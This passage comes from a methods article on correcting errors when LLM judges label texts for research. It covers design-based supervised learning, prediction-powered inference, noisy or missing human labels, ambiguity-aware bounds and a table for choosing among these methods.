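Suppose the prediction for a text is 0.3, its human label would be 1, and each text has a 4 percent chance of being in the sample. If the text is in the sample, its adjusted label is 0.3 + 0.7 / 0.04, or 17.8; otherwise it is 0.3. A label of 17.8 is meaningless for a single text, but the average over many possible samples is 0.04 × 17.8 + 0.96 × 0.3, which is 1, the same as the human label. This would be true even if the prediction were terrible. The researcher then uses the adjusted labels in the regression.

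Texts can have different chances of being sampled, as long as the researcher knows each chance and none is zero. Unequal chances help when a label is rare. For example, an evaluator could have people check half of the answers that the judge flagged as refusals and 2 percent of the rest, which would turn up far more refusals than a simple random sample of the same size.

Studies disagree about how many human labels are enough. Egami and colleagues used 100 for each of 17 data sets. On misinformation, where the model was 78 percent accurate, confidence intervals based on its raw labels contained the true rate less than 1 percent of the time. Intervals corrected with the human labels contained it 96 percent of the time. The corrected estimates had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for estimates from the human labels alone. On toxicity, where the model was only 57 percent accurate,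 the correction reduced the typical error by 0.1 points compared with the human labels alone.

Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found that design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference both became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Design-based supervised learning was more precise on average but less consistent. On one misinformation data set it did worse than using the expert labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why.

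Baumann and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their tests, correction methods greatly reduced false positives, in one case to the intended 5 percent with 100 human labels. But the methods also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk of error, about 20 percent.

These results are compatible because a correction helps only as much as the judge's labels predict the human ones, and with a weak judge it can add more noise than it removes. Two hundred human labels is a reasonable minimum for detecting a large effect, but a small difference or a rare label may require a thousand or more. Comparing two models requires a sample of this size from each.

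### When the human labels are imperfect or missing

Both methods treat the human labels as correct, although trained coders often disagree. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) adds a correction for errors in those labels. Two coders label the random sample, and an expert decides the correct labels for a random part of it. The expert can review disagreements more often, but must also review some texts on which the coders agree, because they may both be wrong. The researcher uses the expert's labels to correct the coders' labels and then uses those to correct the judge's. In the paper's simulations, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with discarding the coders' labels and using only the expert's.

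*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes a method that needs no human labels. It combines at least three imperfect sets of labels, for instance from different models, and estimates each set's error rates from how the sets agree and disagree. It assumes that errors in different sets are unrelated once the researcher accounts for the true label and for features of the text, such as its length or difficulty.

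Judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, so this assumption needs strong evidence. If three models all read "complicated issue" as a sign of balance, their agreement will look like accuracy. Egami and Shin offer statistical tests that can detect some violations, and their method did well in a trial where the assumption held only approximately. But researchers who can afford human labels should collect them. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometrics paper by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, advises economists not to use a model's labels at all if they cannot collect validation data.

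### Ambiguity-aware bounds

A correction also assumes that every text has one right label. When some texts lack a single right label, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range of results.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 texts are clearly positive, 700 are clearly negative and 100 are ambiguous. The positive rate is 20 percent if all the ambiguous texts count as negative and 30 percent if they all count as positive, so the true rate lies between the two. Only a clearer codebook can narrow this range, which, unlike a margin of error, does not shrink as the researcher collects more texts.

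To find the ambiguous texts without reading the whole collection, researchers can have people review a random sample for ambiguity and use disagreement among several models as a rough guide to the rest. They then use the sample to correct that guide, much as in design-based supervised learning. Nakamura and colleagues recommend counting a text as ambiguous when in doubt, because wrongly doing so only makes the range wider than necessary.

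One test of this approach used a study of which countries describe climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. In a random sample of 200 speech segments, 24 were judged ambiguous. In one, the speaker called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not meet the definition's other requirement, which was to suggest that the Security Council should deal with it. The usual correction gave a much more precise estimate than the bounds did, but different defensible labels for the ambiguous segments could reverse the sign of the result.

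Bounds on a comparison can be too wide, though. If 20 to 30 percent of one party's posts are extremist and 15 to 25 percent of the other's are, the difference could be anything from −5 to +15 points. But it would be −5 only if the coder counted every ambiguous post from the first party as acceptable and every ambiguous post from the second as extremist, which few codebook rules would do. A researcher can therefore also report the difference under each plausible rule, applied to both parties alike.

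### Which method to use

| Problem | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A judge misreports one overall rate | The standard correction | Sensitivity and specificity that also hold for the new answers |
| A judge may treat two models or parties differently | Prediction-powered inference, separately for each | A random human-labeled sample from each |
| The labels go into a regression, or the category is rare | Design-based supervised learning | A known chance of human labeling for every text |
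| Human coders make mistakes that an expert could settle | The version by Chew and Williams | Expert labels for a random part of the sample |
| Nobody can supply human labels | The method by Egami and Shin | Three or more sets of labels with unrelated errors |
| Some texts fit more than one label | Ambiguity-aware bounds | A human review of ambiguity in a random sample |
| The result changes with the model or prompt | Choices fixed in advance, with every result published | A plan written before the analysis |

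No method in the table can correct for bias in the human labels. If the people who label the sample overlook half of the answers that are biased against conservatives, prediction-powered inference will correct the judge towards their labels, and the final rate will also leave out half of those answers. If the judge had caught them, the correction would make its results worse. An expert's errors would affect the results of Chew and Williams's version in the same way, because it estimates only the labels that the expert's procedure would assign.

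Correcting coding errors cannot fix a badly defined concept. If coders measure bias by counting words, even a perfect correction will only give a precise estimate of how often one side gets more words.
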